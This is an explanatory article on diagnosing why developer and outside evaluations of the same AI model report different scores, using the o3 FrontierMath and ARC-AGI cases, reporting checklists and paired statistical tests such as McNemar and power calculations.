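# Comparing two evaluations of the same AI system: finding the cause of a difference

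## What can differ between two evaluations of one system

An evaluation of an AI system is one or more runs of a test on that system, together with the resulting score or verdict. Developers evaluate their models before release, and outside teams often evaluate the same models again. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, expects an outside assessment to confirm the developer's claims, add an independent method and supply expertise the developer may lack. The outside result often differs from the developer's, and the difference is hard to interpret because the two teams have usually done several things differently.

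In a hypothetical example, a developer announces that its new model solves 70% of the tasks in a test of computer-security skills. Six weeks later, an outside team runs a test with the same name on a model with the same name and gets 50%. Both teams calculated their scores correctly. Following how a score is produced from the beginning can help show what might have caused the 20-point difference.

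### How a score comes about

A test starts with a task, which is one problem with stated inputs and a criterion for success, such as finding a hidden flaw in a small program. The prompt is the text that presents the task to the model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one point in training, and a single product name can cover several checkpoints.

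Users rarely interact with a checkpoint's weights alone. The provider serves them with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's own), a reasoning setting that controls how long the model works before answering, and software that runs the model on the provider's machines. The provider also adds safeguards, meaning refusal training and separate filters that stop the model from answering certain requests. The checkpoint and everything served with it make up the system. An outside team normally accesses the system through an endpoint, the address where the provider makes it available to outside users.

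A question with a one-line answer needs little more. For longer work, a harness, also called a scaffold, runs the model in a loop. It passes on the prompt, carries out the tool calls the model requests, feeds back the results, trims the history when it grows too long, and stops the run at some limit. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the result counts as a success.

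Results depend heavily on what the grader checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end its transcript by saying the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads the transcript and one that queries the database can reach opposite verdicts on the same run.

Each attempt at a task is a trial. Model outputs vary between trials, so evaluators run several and combine the results, and the rule for combining them can change the score a lot. Suppose a system succeeds in 70% of trials on every task, and the trials are independent. If the score is the average over trials, the system gets 70%. If a task counts only when both of two trials succeed, it gets 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The scoring rule alone would account for the invented gap, even if the model performed identically in both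 evaluations.

The test is everything a written specification can set, including the scoring rule. The evaluator is the team that runs the test and makes the choices the specification leaves open. Many of those choices concern elicitation, which means tuning prompts and tools to get a model's best performance. The access level covers what the evaluator may query, see or switch off in the system, what they may learn about it, and how long they have access. Chance is the fifth possible source of a difference.

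| Source | What it takes in | How it might yield 70% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Test (T) | Tasks, prompts, harness, budgets, computing environment, scoring rule | The developer's specification allows 200 steps per task, the outside team's allows 50 |
| Evaluator (E) | Choices the specification leaves open, including elicitation | The developer's staff tuned their prompts for a month, the outside team for two days |
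| Access (A) | What the evaluator may query, see, switch off or learn, and for how long | The outside team could not switch off the safeguards, and the model refused tasks it could have solved |
| System (S) | Checkpoint, system prompt, reasoning setting, serving software | The developer replaced the checkpoint between the two dates |
| Chance | Variation between repeated runs under identical conditions | The developer had a lucky run and the outside team an unlucky one |

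Epoch AI, a research organisation that independently runs many such tests, examined each step from the prompt to the serving hardware and concluded that any two scores on the same test are hard to compare. Many of the variables seem unimportant on their own, but their effects add up.

### One difference and at least four unknowns

A short equation shows why the two scores cannot identify the cause:

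Y = m(T, E, A, S) + noise

Y is the reported score. The term m(T, E, A, S) is the average score that this test, evaluator, access level and system would produce if the evaluation were repeated endlessly, and the noise is the difference between that average and the score from the actual run. Some noise remains even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluation bodies, attributes part of this noise to how providers process requests in batches.

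Now subtract the outside team's score from the developer's. In the simplest case the contributions of the four factors just add up:

20 points = t + e + a + s + noise

Here t is what the difference between the tests contributes, e is what the difference between the evaluators contributes, and so on. Apart from the noise, the two reports give one equation with four unknowns. The equation holds if t is 20 and the others are zero, if a is 20 and the others are zero, or if all four are 5. It also holds if the test difference contributes 35 points in the developer's favour and a newer checkpoint, 15 points better than the old one, offsets part of that. More trials under the same two sets of conditions would reduce the noise but would not help separate the other four terms. Equal scores are just as ambiguous, because if both reports give 60%, a 20-point effect of access may have cancelled an opposite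 20-point effect of the system.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's published scores and to investigate substantial discrepancies. This advice appears under the heading of degraded serving, which means that a host runs the model badly. Degraded serving is a sensible thing to suspect, but a different harness or a refusal filter could produce a similar discrepancy.

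Teams need new runs to separate the unknowns. In a controlled re-run, a team repeats an evaluation with one named factor changed and the rest held fixed. If both runs use the same tasks, an analyst can make a paired comparison, which compares the results task by task and so removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks. When the original checkpoint is gone, the teams can instead run a control model through both evaluations to see how far the evaluations themselves differ. A control model is an unchanged model, usually one with downloadable weights. The residual is the part of the gap that remains after the teams have matched every factor they can.

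### Rules for borderline cases

Several common differences could go under more than one heading, and an analyst who files them inconsistently will count some of them twice.

A choice belongs to the test if it is in the written specification, and otherwise to the evaluator. For example, GPQA-Diamond is a fixed set of 198 multiple-choice questions, but Epoch AI compared four public software packages for running it and found four different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. If the two teams' specifications name different packages, any resulting difference in scores comes from the tests. If both specifications name only GPQA-Diamond and each team picks its own package, the same difference comes from the evaluators. The distinction depends on whether a third team could reproduce the run from the specification alone. Tuned prompts therefore belong to the evaluator until someone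 writes them into the specification.

Whether safeguards are on or off counts as a difference in access. This is slightly artificial, since safeguards are part of the system and a team that queries a model without its filters is querying a different system. But an outside team cannot turn the filters off by itself, so closing this kind of gap requires the developer to grant wider access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into model access, information and time. They treat disabled filters, and "helpful-only" versions of a model that do not refuse, as things a developer can give to an evaluator who still sees only inputs and outputs. If the developer rewrites a filter for all users between the two evaluations, that counts as a change in the system.

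A difference in host or serving setup also counts as a difference in the system, because the serving software helps produce the answers. Epoch AI puts it under "model access", which makes sense for someone choosing where to send queries. When Epoch AI ran several downloadable models through different providers, the scores varied, in part because some hosts cut answers off early. An evaluator would get cut-off answers from such a host even with every permission the developer could grant.

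### When one factor alters the effect of another

The sum t + e + a + s assumes that each factor contributes the same amount whatever the others are, which is often false. A month of prompt tuning may add ten points when the filters are off and nothing when a filter blocks the request before it reaches the model. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it makes the shortage of information much worse. Four factors with two versions each, the developer's and the outside team's, give sixteen combinations, and the two reports cover only two of them. With interactions, the gap is a sum of fifteen terms: four for single factors, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four together.

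Researchers have looked closely at how harness and model interact, perhaps with the cleanest design in *MedicalHarness*. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, with the serving setup held fixed. They write each score as the sum of an overall mean, a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction between the two and a run-to-run deviation. The harness effect and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variance, and no harness was best for every model and task. Gemma4-26B answered 49% of questions about long patient histories correctly under the ZeroClaw harness and 77% under Codex. On clinical calculations, its scores under the two harnesses were very low and almost identical.

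Averaging over models can hide a harness's effect on a particular model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models under five harnesses on compliance with banking conduct rules. The harnesses' averages across models were close, ranging from 87.3% to 92.1%. But qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly under a harness with a built-in reviewer and 82.1% under one where it could reach the bank's policy only by searching. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the harness made no detectable difference. The paper's direct test of whether harness effects differ between models gave p = 0.07, so its authors call the evidence suggestive. Their caution is justified, because a significant effect in one model and none in another does not prove that the two models differ.

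The effect of a harness plausibly depends on the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harness which makes the model check its own work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites failures that occur only when a model with particular habits runs in a harness that parses its output in a particular way.

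The usual size of such interactions is less clear. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three harnesses with two models on 50 coding tasks and found pass rates within 8 percentage points of each other, although the cost per solved task differed forty-fold. With so few tasks, they could easily have missed a modest interaction. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also found a small model–harness component, which stayed small whichever combination of benchmark and harness was left out. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models, since earlier work reviewed in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) suggests that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness.

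Changing the benchmark can also affect different systems differently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) attributes about 59% of the random variance in its safety scores to models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. The study covered only six models, though, and its estimate of how consistent a model's standing would be across benchmarks and scaffolds has an uncertainty range that covers nearly everything from 0 to 1.

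Results from other models are therefore limited evidence about the invented pair. A published finding that the developer's harness adds ten points to another model's score is a reason to suspect the harness, but it doesn't measure the harness's effect in this case. Results from a control model have the same limitation.

### Why the cause matters

The right response depends on the cause. If the outside team's copy of the test contained tasks that no answer could pass, someone has to repair the test, and both teams may have to run it again. If the gap came from choices that weren't written down, the teams should share their logs and prompts to see what each did. If restricted access caused the gap, the developer should widen access and let the outside team try again. If the developer changed the system, the old score may describe a version that is no longer available, and the new version needs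 its own test. If the gap came from chance, the teams should run more trials.

Responding to the wrong cause can do harm. Suppose the developer has promised extra protections for any model that scores above 60% on this test, and the outside team got 50% because the safeguards refused some of the tasks. Both scores are then correct, because the 50% measures what an ordinary user can get from the model and the developer's 70% measures what someone who defeats the safeguards can get. A regulator who took the lower score as a correction of the higher one would drop the protections for a model that needs them. If the cause were instead a set of broken tasks, giving the outside team deeper access would not close the gap, and it would add to the security risks that Charnock and colleagues describe, such as leaks of proprietary information.

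The two evaluation reports may rule out some causes without new runs if they contain enough detail, but reports often don't. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that system cards, the documents in which developers publish evaluation results alongside a new model, can give little detail about how the developer reached those results.

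## What the published reports show about each test

Before anyone does new runs, an analyst should fill in one comparison sheet for both reports, with a row for each setting that could have affected the score and a column for each evaluation. The analyst should mark each entry as stated by the evaluator, inferred, or unknown. Filling a blank with the usual default can make two settings appear to match and hide a possible cause of the difference.

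The analyst should record at the top of the sheet which copy of each report they read, and when. Developers edit their reports after publication, sometimes within hours. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared saved copies of the announcement. A score for Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. Two analysts citing the same web page could therefore have started from scores almost ten points apart.

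### What each field can hide

The first rows identify the system. They should give the exact model identifier and its date, because different models can share a product name. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the name of an existing model. The identifier and date may still not reveal a change in the system prompt. On the day it released its reasoning model o3, OpenAI (2025) revised two of the model's scores to reflect a system prompt that it had not used in the original evaluation.

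The endpoint has its own row. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one most evaluators use. Evaluators may also switch endpoints for practical reasons. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on Tier 4, the most difficult part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath set of very hard mathematics problems. Staff ran the model by hand on the ChatGPT website because the programming interface kept timing out.

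If the safeguards row is blank, readers may miss refusals that the grader counted as wrong answers. The reasoning setting needs two entries if possible, one for the level the evaluator requested and one for the level the host delivered. When Epoch AI queried gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, through the intermediary OpenRouter, one host did not receive the correct setting, so the model performed the same at all three requested levels of reasoning. A report listing only the requested levels would not have shown this fault.

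The sheet needs the test's version and the number of tasks used. In its o3 announcement, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and left out 23 that would not run on its machines. Those 23 tasks could have changed the score by less than five points, so they can't explain most of a 15-point gap. A new version of a test can matter much more. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so earlier scores come from a substantially different test.

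The harness row should name the software, its version and the tools it gives the model, with the token and time limits beside it. A token is a short piece of text, and evaluators usually cap how many a model may read and write per task. The November 2025 changelog entry in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget because models were increasingly reaching the old limit. Epoch AI then re-ran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so anyone comparing an older model with a newer one on that leaderboard needs to check which budget each had.

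The number of attempts is easy to confuse with the statistic calculated from them. An evaluator who runs each task eight times might report the average over attempts, the share of tasks solved at least once, or the accuracy of one answer chosen from the eight. The agent OpenAI built into ChatGPT in 2025 scored 41.6 on the exam-style test Humanity's Last Exam with one attempt per question, and 44.4 when it made up to eight attempts and submitted the answer in which it reported most confidence. Two runs can also have the same average but solve different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one on the website and one through a harness, that each solved 13% of the problems, but not all the same ones. Together, the two runs solved 17%.

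Errors are failures of the connection or the host, and the sheet should record how many there were and how the evaluator scored them, because they can change a result substantially. Grok 4, a model from xAI, solved 2% of Tier 4 in July 2025, or one problem out of 48. Epoch AI had connection errors on eight of the 48 problems and sent them straight to scoring, where they would generally count as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored nine out of 48, or 19%. That assumption is very generous, but the possible range is wide enough that the 2% is weak evidence in a comparison with another team's number.

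A grader can reject a correct answer for its format. In Epoch AI's tests, Yi-34B-Chat, an older downloadable model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option questions on which random guessing would average 25%. Epoch AI attributes such scores to answers that lacked the required final line. The grader can also differ between two columns of the same table. *ChatGPT agent*, a document OpenAI published with that agent, compares the agent with an earlier model, deep research, on a multilingual test. OpenAI made the grader stricter between the two models' tests but did not update the earlier model's scores, which it estimated the new grader would lower by about 3%.

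### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known public gap of this kind involves OpenAI's o3, which the company announced on 20 December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* puts the model's FrontierMath score at 25.2%. Earlier models had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result for the released model, about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, covered this result as a sign that the model did worse than OpenAI had first stated.

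Here are the rows of the sheet that bear most on the gap:

| Field | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 before release | o3 as released |
| Tasks | Possibly the 180 problems of the November 2024 set | The 290 private problems of the February 2025 set |
| Harness | OpenAI's own, details unknown | Epoch AI's own, with a Python tool |
| Token limit | Unknown | Probably 100,000 per problem (inferred) |
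| Statistic | Two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25% | One score, about 10% |

The token limit is an inference from the changelog. Epoch AI raised its limit to 1,000,000 tokens per problem in November 2025, so the limit just before that was 100,000, and Epoch AI lists no earlier change.

Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's run and offered three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness, used more computing time on each problem, or run a different subset of problems (180 instead of 290).

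The change of subset could easily account for a few points of the fall from 25.2% to about 10%, but it could account for all or nearly all of the fall only if several unlikely things happened together. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If all 180 were among the later 290, and o3 would have failed every one of the other 110, it would still have scored about 16% on the 290. Ten problems that Epoch AI has made public are not among the 290. If the 180 included all ten and o3 solved them all, the score would drop to 12%. This argument would be weaker if Epoch AI had replaced many of the original problems between November and February.

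The 25.2% reported in the press cannot be the share of 180 problems solved in one pass, because solving 45 gives 25.0% and solving 46 gives 25.6%. If the figure is accurate, OpenAI averaged several runs, used a different number of problems, or computed a different statistic.

OpenAI's December announcement may explain part of the difference. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, a Second Thoughts blog post from the time, describes the announcement's chart, which showed o3's results with a dark and a light bar. On FrontierMath, the lower score was at most 10%, close to what Epoch AI measured four months later. If the lower score came from an ordinary single run, the two teams roughly agreed, and the 15-point gap is between two ways OpenAI ran o3. It is unclear how those two runs differed. Extra computing time, tools, a better harness or a vote over many attempts could each explain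 the higher score.

The two teams' scores also differ for a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, compares OpenAI's claim of over 32% with Epoch AI's 11%. OpenAI said that its figure was for first attempts, which rules out counting the best of several tries, and that the model ran at high reasoning effort with a Python tool. Epoch AI also used high reasoning effort, and its harness provides Python, so those settings roughly match. The use of a subset again does not explain the whole gap, because 32% of 180 is about 58 problems, and solving only those 58 out of 290 would still give 20%. A difference in harness or computing time is therefore the likelier explanation for much of the o3-mini gap, unless the serving setup differed in a way that neither team described. It is reasonable to suspect the same for o3, though the o3-mini results do not measure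 it.

Many readers at the time suspected another cause, that OpenAI had seen the problems. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for those to a 50-problem set that Epoch AI was still preparing. Having the solutions doesn't show that anyone trained a model on them. It would also explain the gap only if it had helped the December run more than the April run, for example because the two checkpoints had different training data. Later results are ambiguous. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems outside the held-out set and 42% of those in it. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems outside the set and 55% of those in it. Neither difference was statistically significant,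 and GPT-5.4 Pro is a later model than o3.

Refusals seem unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI rebuilt its refusal training for the released o3, but the additions it describes concern biological threats, malware and attempts to get round the safeguards, none of which has much to do with number theory.

### The same model name on ARC-AGI

The model itself may also have changed between the two dates. The evidence for this comes from a different test, ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, published both sets of results. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the December o3 solved 75.7% of 100 semi-private tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 solved 41% at low reasoning effort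 and 53% at medium.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December version. Unlike the December version, which handled only text, the released model also took images. OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and other product uses, and offered it with less computing time than the December version had used. OpenAI had also trained the December version on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, but said it had not directly trained the released model on the puzzles.

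Missing answers account for little of this drop. At medium effort, o3 returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize scored the other seven as wrong. Had all seven been right, the score would have been 60%, well below 75.7%. At high effort, o3 answered too few tasks for a useful comparison. It answered 37 and got 82% of those right, or about 30, so its score over all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize also noticed that the early answers were more accurate than the later ones, so the 37 tasks were probably easier than average. It kept the high-effort result off its leaderboard, which seems right.

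This comparison is cleaner than the FrontierMath one because one evaluator ran the same set of tasks both times. But the five differences were all present at once, and the number of samples may also have changed. ARC Prize said in December that it had not tested a version without ARC training, a test that would have isolated the effect of one of the five differences.

OpenAI's confirmation concerned the model that ARC Prize had tested. The same checkpoint, or a closely related one, probably produced the FrontierMath score announced on the same day, but ARC Prize's account doesn't establish that. The size of the ARC drop also doesn't show how large a drop to expect on FrontierMath, because part of the ARC drop may come from training on ARC puzzles, which would presumably help less with research mathematics.

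The FrontierMath gap could therefore come from a different model, a stronger harness or more computing time, and more reading will not separate these explanations. The last two overlap, because a harness that makes hundreds of attempts and picks one also uses more computing time. OpenAI could separate the explanations by running the released o3 in its December harness, or the December checkpoint in Epoch AI's harness. Epoch AI could not run the December checkpoint without OpenAI's help, because OpenAI never released it to the public.

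### Three grades of conclusion

Reading alone can support conclusions of different strength, and a comparison should label each of them with one of three grades.

*Cause shown* requires that the reports establish a difference and measure its effect on this system's score. The two December runs on ARC-AGI-1 qualify. They used the same model, tasks and evaluator, and the score rose 11.8 points when the number of samples per task went from 6 to 1,024. The ChatGPT agent's result on Humanity's Last Exam also qualifies, because its score rose 2.8 points when it chose among up to eight attempts. Both grades depend on the assumption that the rise is larger than chance would produce.

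*Cause plausible* means that the reports give good reason to think a difference existed and could have moved the score in the observed direction, but nobody has measured its effect. For the FrontierMath gap, this label applies to the harness, computing time and a change of model. For the drop on ARC-AGI-1, it applies to each of the five differences between the two versions of o3. The system almost certainly changed in the ARC case, but nobody knows how much each difference contributed to the drop.

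*Cause unknown* applies when the fields that would reveal a difference are blank. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI believes that evaluation settings caused the difference, but says the exact source is hard to determine because evaluators often leave out their prompt and temperature. It may well be right about the settings, but an informed guess about blank fields should still get the lowest grade.

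Each grade applies to a specific claim, and one case can contain several claims. For example, it is plausible that the smaller subset contributed to o3's higher score, but the arithmetic above makes it very hard to maintain that the subset explains the whole gap. This distinction matters because a developer defending a high score and a critic attacking it can each pick a plausible cause and present it as the full explanation. The sheet can also rule out a cause, which is often its most useful result. Calculating a limit, such as the one for the seven missing ARC answers, takes a minute and saves a re-run.

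### What evaluators are asked to disclose

The evaluators could have written down most of the details missing in the o3 case. In January 2026 NIST published draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on running automated tests of language models and agents, and it accepted comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and tests, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

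*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reviews the draft's practices in detail. According to the comment, the draft says evaluators should document their protocol settings, including the number of trials per task. The draft also recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual tasks alongside the totals, and that they qualify the claims they draw from the results. It lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model did, as an emerging practice.

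The Princeton group thinks repeated trials should be a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents their number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group runs each task five times in its own work, and it also wants evaluators to report how much the result on each task varied between runs. Reporting this would help a good deal when comparing two reports, because a system that fails the same 30 tasks every time has a different problem from one that fails a different 30 on each run, even though their averages are the same.

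Results for individual tasks would probably have helped most with o3. If OpenAI had published a pass or fail for each numbered problem, Epoch AI could have compared the two runs on the problems they shared. This would have ruled out the choice of problems as a cause of the difference, leaving only the harness, the computing time and the model.

Transcripts would fill in more rows, because they show refusals, cut-off answers and connection errors directly. But publishing a model's full work on a private problem also publishes the problem, and a future model may then train on it. A list of passes and fails largely avoids this risk. Epoch AI makes its FrontierMath logs public for only ten problems and uses a CAPTCHA to keep automated crawlers out of its log viewer. For the private problems, evaluators could show the transcripts to the other team under an agreement and publish only the list.

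## Whether the gap is larger than chance

An analyst who has both lists of passes and fails can also check how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. If it often would, the gap doesn't need another explanation. The answer depends heavily on the number of tasks. In the invented case of 70% and 50%, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in 1,000 if the test had 100 tasks, and about six times in 100 if it had 40.

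### Two sources of noise

Chance enters in two places. Whoever built the test chose these questions and not other, equally good ones, and the model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question i as x + ε, where x is the average score the model would get on that question over endless attempts and ε is the luck of one attempt. The variance of the whole test score, meaning its average squared distance from its long-run value, is then

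Var(score) = (Var(x) + average Var(ε)) / n

where n is the number of questions. The first term reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and the second reflects the randomness of the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise.

Tests with the same average score can have very different mixtures of variation between questions and variation between repeated answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report* gives the example of two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On a set about logical fallacies, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but answers to the same question varied more. Scores from repeated runs would therefore differ more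 on the fallacy set.

Which sources of noise matter depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind, of which the test contains only a sample.

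When two evaluations use the same questions, the relevant measure is benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on those particular questions. Neither team can have had an easier selection, so only prediction noise is left, which is the variation in the system's answers when it is asked the same question again. Data noise, which comes from the selection of questions, also matters if the teams used different subsets, as OpenAI and Epoch AI may have done with o3, or if the analyst wants to claim that, say, the developer's harness would help on similar questions outside the test.

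With one attempt per question, nobody can separate the two kinds of noise, and the usual formula covers both. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and its long-run value, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

for a score p on n questions. For the difference between two independent scores it is

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

These formulas need only the published totals, so they can be used on the gaps in the o3 case. If OpenAI's 25.2% came from 180 FrontierMath problems and Epoch AI's 10% from 290, with one answer per problem, the gap is about four standard errors, which chance is very unlikely to produce. On 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, o3's score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% when it made more attempts per task. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 3% of the time.

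The formulas overstate the uncertainty, though, when both runs use the same questions. NIST notes that they give needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy because they count the selection of questions as noise.

### One pair of runs, two verdicts

On a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, run A might get 147 right (74.2%) and run B 159 (80.3%). The standard errors are 3.1 and 2.8 points, which combine to give a standard error of 4.2 points for the difference. Dividing the gap of 6.1 points by 4.2 gives a z-score of about 1.44. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the two runs had the same underlying accuracy, is about 0.15. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the gap could easily be chance.

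Now suppose both teams release their results for each question:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 139 | 8 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 31 |

The two runs had the same outcome on 170 questions, so only the other 28 provide information about which run did better. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two language models on Yiddish, sets out the appropriate calculation, the exact McNemar test. If nothing but chance separates the runs, each of the 28 questions is as likely to favour A as B. A fair coin tossed 28 times gives eight heads or fewer with probability 0.018. Doubling this to allow for a gap in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.036, so the gap is now significant.

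Pairing the questions leaves the scores unchanged but gives a better estimate of the noise. The first calculation was implicitly based on the two runs being unrelated, in which case about 70 questions would have changed outcome between them. Only 28 did, because the runs mostly agreed on which questions were hard. A lead of 12 questions is fairly unusual when only 28 change, though it would be unremarkable if 70 did. Pairing cuts the standard error from 4.2 points to 2.6.

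The coin argument works for a fixed set of questions, even if some are much harder than others. If the system has the same chance of answering a question correctly in both runs, it is as likely to get that question right only in A as only in B.

Several versions of the test are in use, and they can disagree near the threshold. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation with a correction for small counts, which would give a p-value of 0.038 here, compared with 0.023 without the correction. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a pair of models on the HellaSwag benchmark for which the approximation gave 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. The analyst should therefore choose the version before seeing the result.

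The only records needed are a pass or fail for each question and question identifiers that match across the two lists. Without these records, scores of 147 and 159 could mean that results changed on anywhere from 12 to 90 questions, which gives exact p-values from about 0.0005 to about 0.25. The Ukrainian study released all 19 models' scores on every item, so anyone can repeat its comparisons without running a model.

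When the records are missing, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score. In the example, that is 3.1 points, so the gap is 1.95 standard errors, which is close enough to the threshold to be a good reason to ask for the records.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

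Power is the probability that a comparison will detect a real difference of a given size. Before paying for new runs, the teams should work out how many tasks they need for adequate power, which by convention means 80%. For paired runs with one attempt per task, a good approximation is

n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

where δ is the difference the teams want to detect and d is the share of tasks whose outcome changes between the runs. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 0.84 to 80% power. To detect 5 points when 15% of tasks change outcome, the teams need 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 470 tasks. An unpaired comparison of scores near 75% and 80% would need about 1,090 tasks in each run. This saving is typical. Across 40 comparisons between downloadable models, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula asked for a median of 2.15 times as many questions.

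| Share of tasks that change outcome | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 120 |
| 15% | 1,310 | 470 | 180 |
| 30% | 2,620 | 940 | 370 |

Solved for δ, the formula gives the smallest difference that a test of fixed size can reliably detect, δ ≈ 2.80 × √(d/n). This smallest difference can vary considerably between two comparisons on the same test. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, points out that a gain of 3.0 points from one technique was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from another, because the first changed far fewer answers. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a test in twelve languages that uses a stricter threshold of 0.01, the five best systems disagreed on only 3.6% of the 322 items. Even so, the largest gap among them was 2.8 points, below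 the 3.6 points that the test could reliably detect.

The example with 198 questions also falls short of this standard. With 28 changes, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 7.5 points, and the observed gap was 6.1. Although that gap was significant, a repeat with the same number of questions could easily miss a real effect of that size. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 290 questions. Significant results from tests that are too small also tend to overstate the effect, because only the larger estimates pass the threshold. An analyst should report the interval, here about 1 to 11 points, as well as whether the result was significant.

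The teams can estimate d by running one unchanged setup twice. It may be larger than they expect. If the model's chance of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, a third of the outcomes would change between the two runs.

### Repeated runs

The other way to reduce noise is to attempt each question several times. Averaging K attempts divides the prediction noise by K but does not change the data noise. For a test with 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one attempt to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. That calculation is about generalized accuracy, where data noise limits how small the detectable difference can get. This limit does not apply if the two evaluations share their questions and the claim is only about those questions. Under the same assumption about the randomness of the answers, the detectable difference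 then falls from about 11.5 points to about 3.6.

Wang finds that prediction noise is usually the larger part of the total noise in a paired comparison, so averaging over several runs tends to be worth the extra runs. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, a gap between single runs must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

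With repeated attempts, the analyst works out each question's pass rate in both evaluations and averages the differences. For a fixed set of questions, the standard error follows from

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ (v_A/K_A + v_B/K_B)

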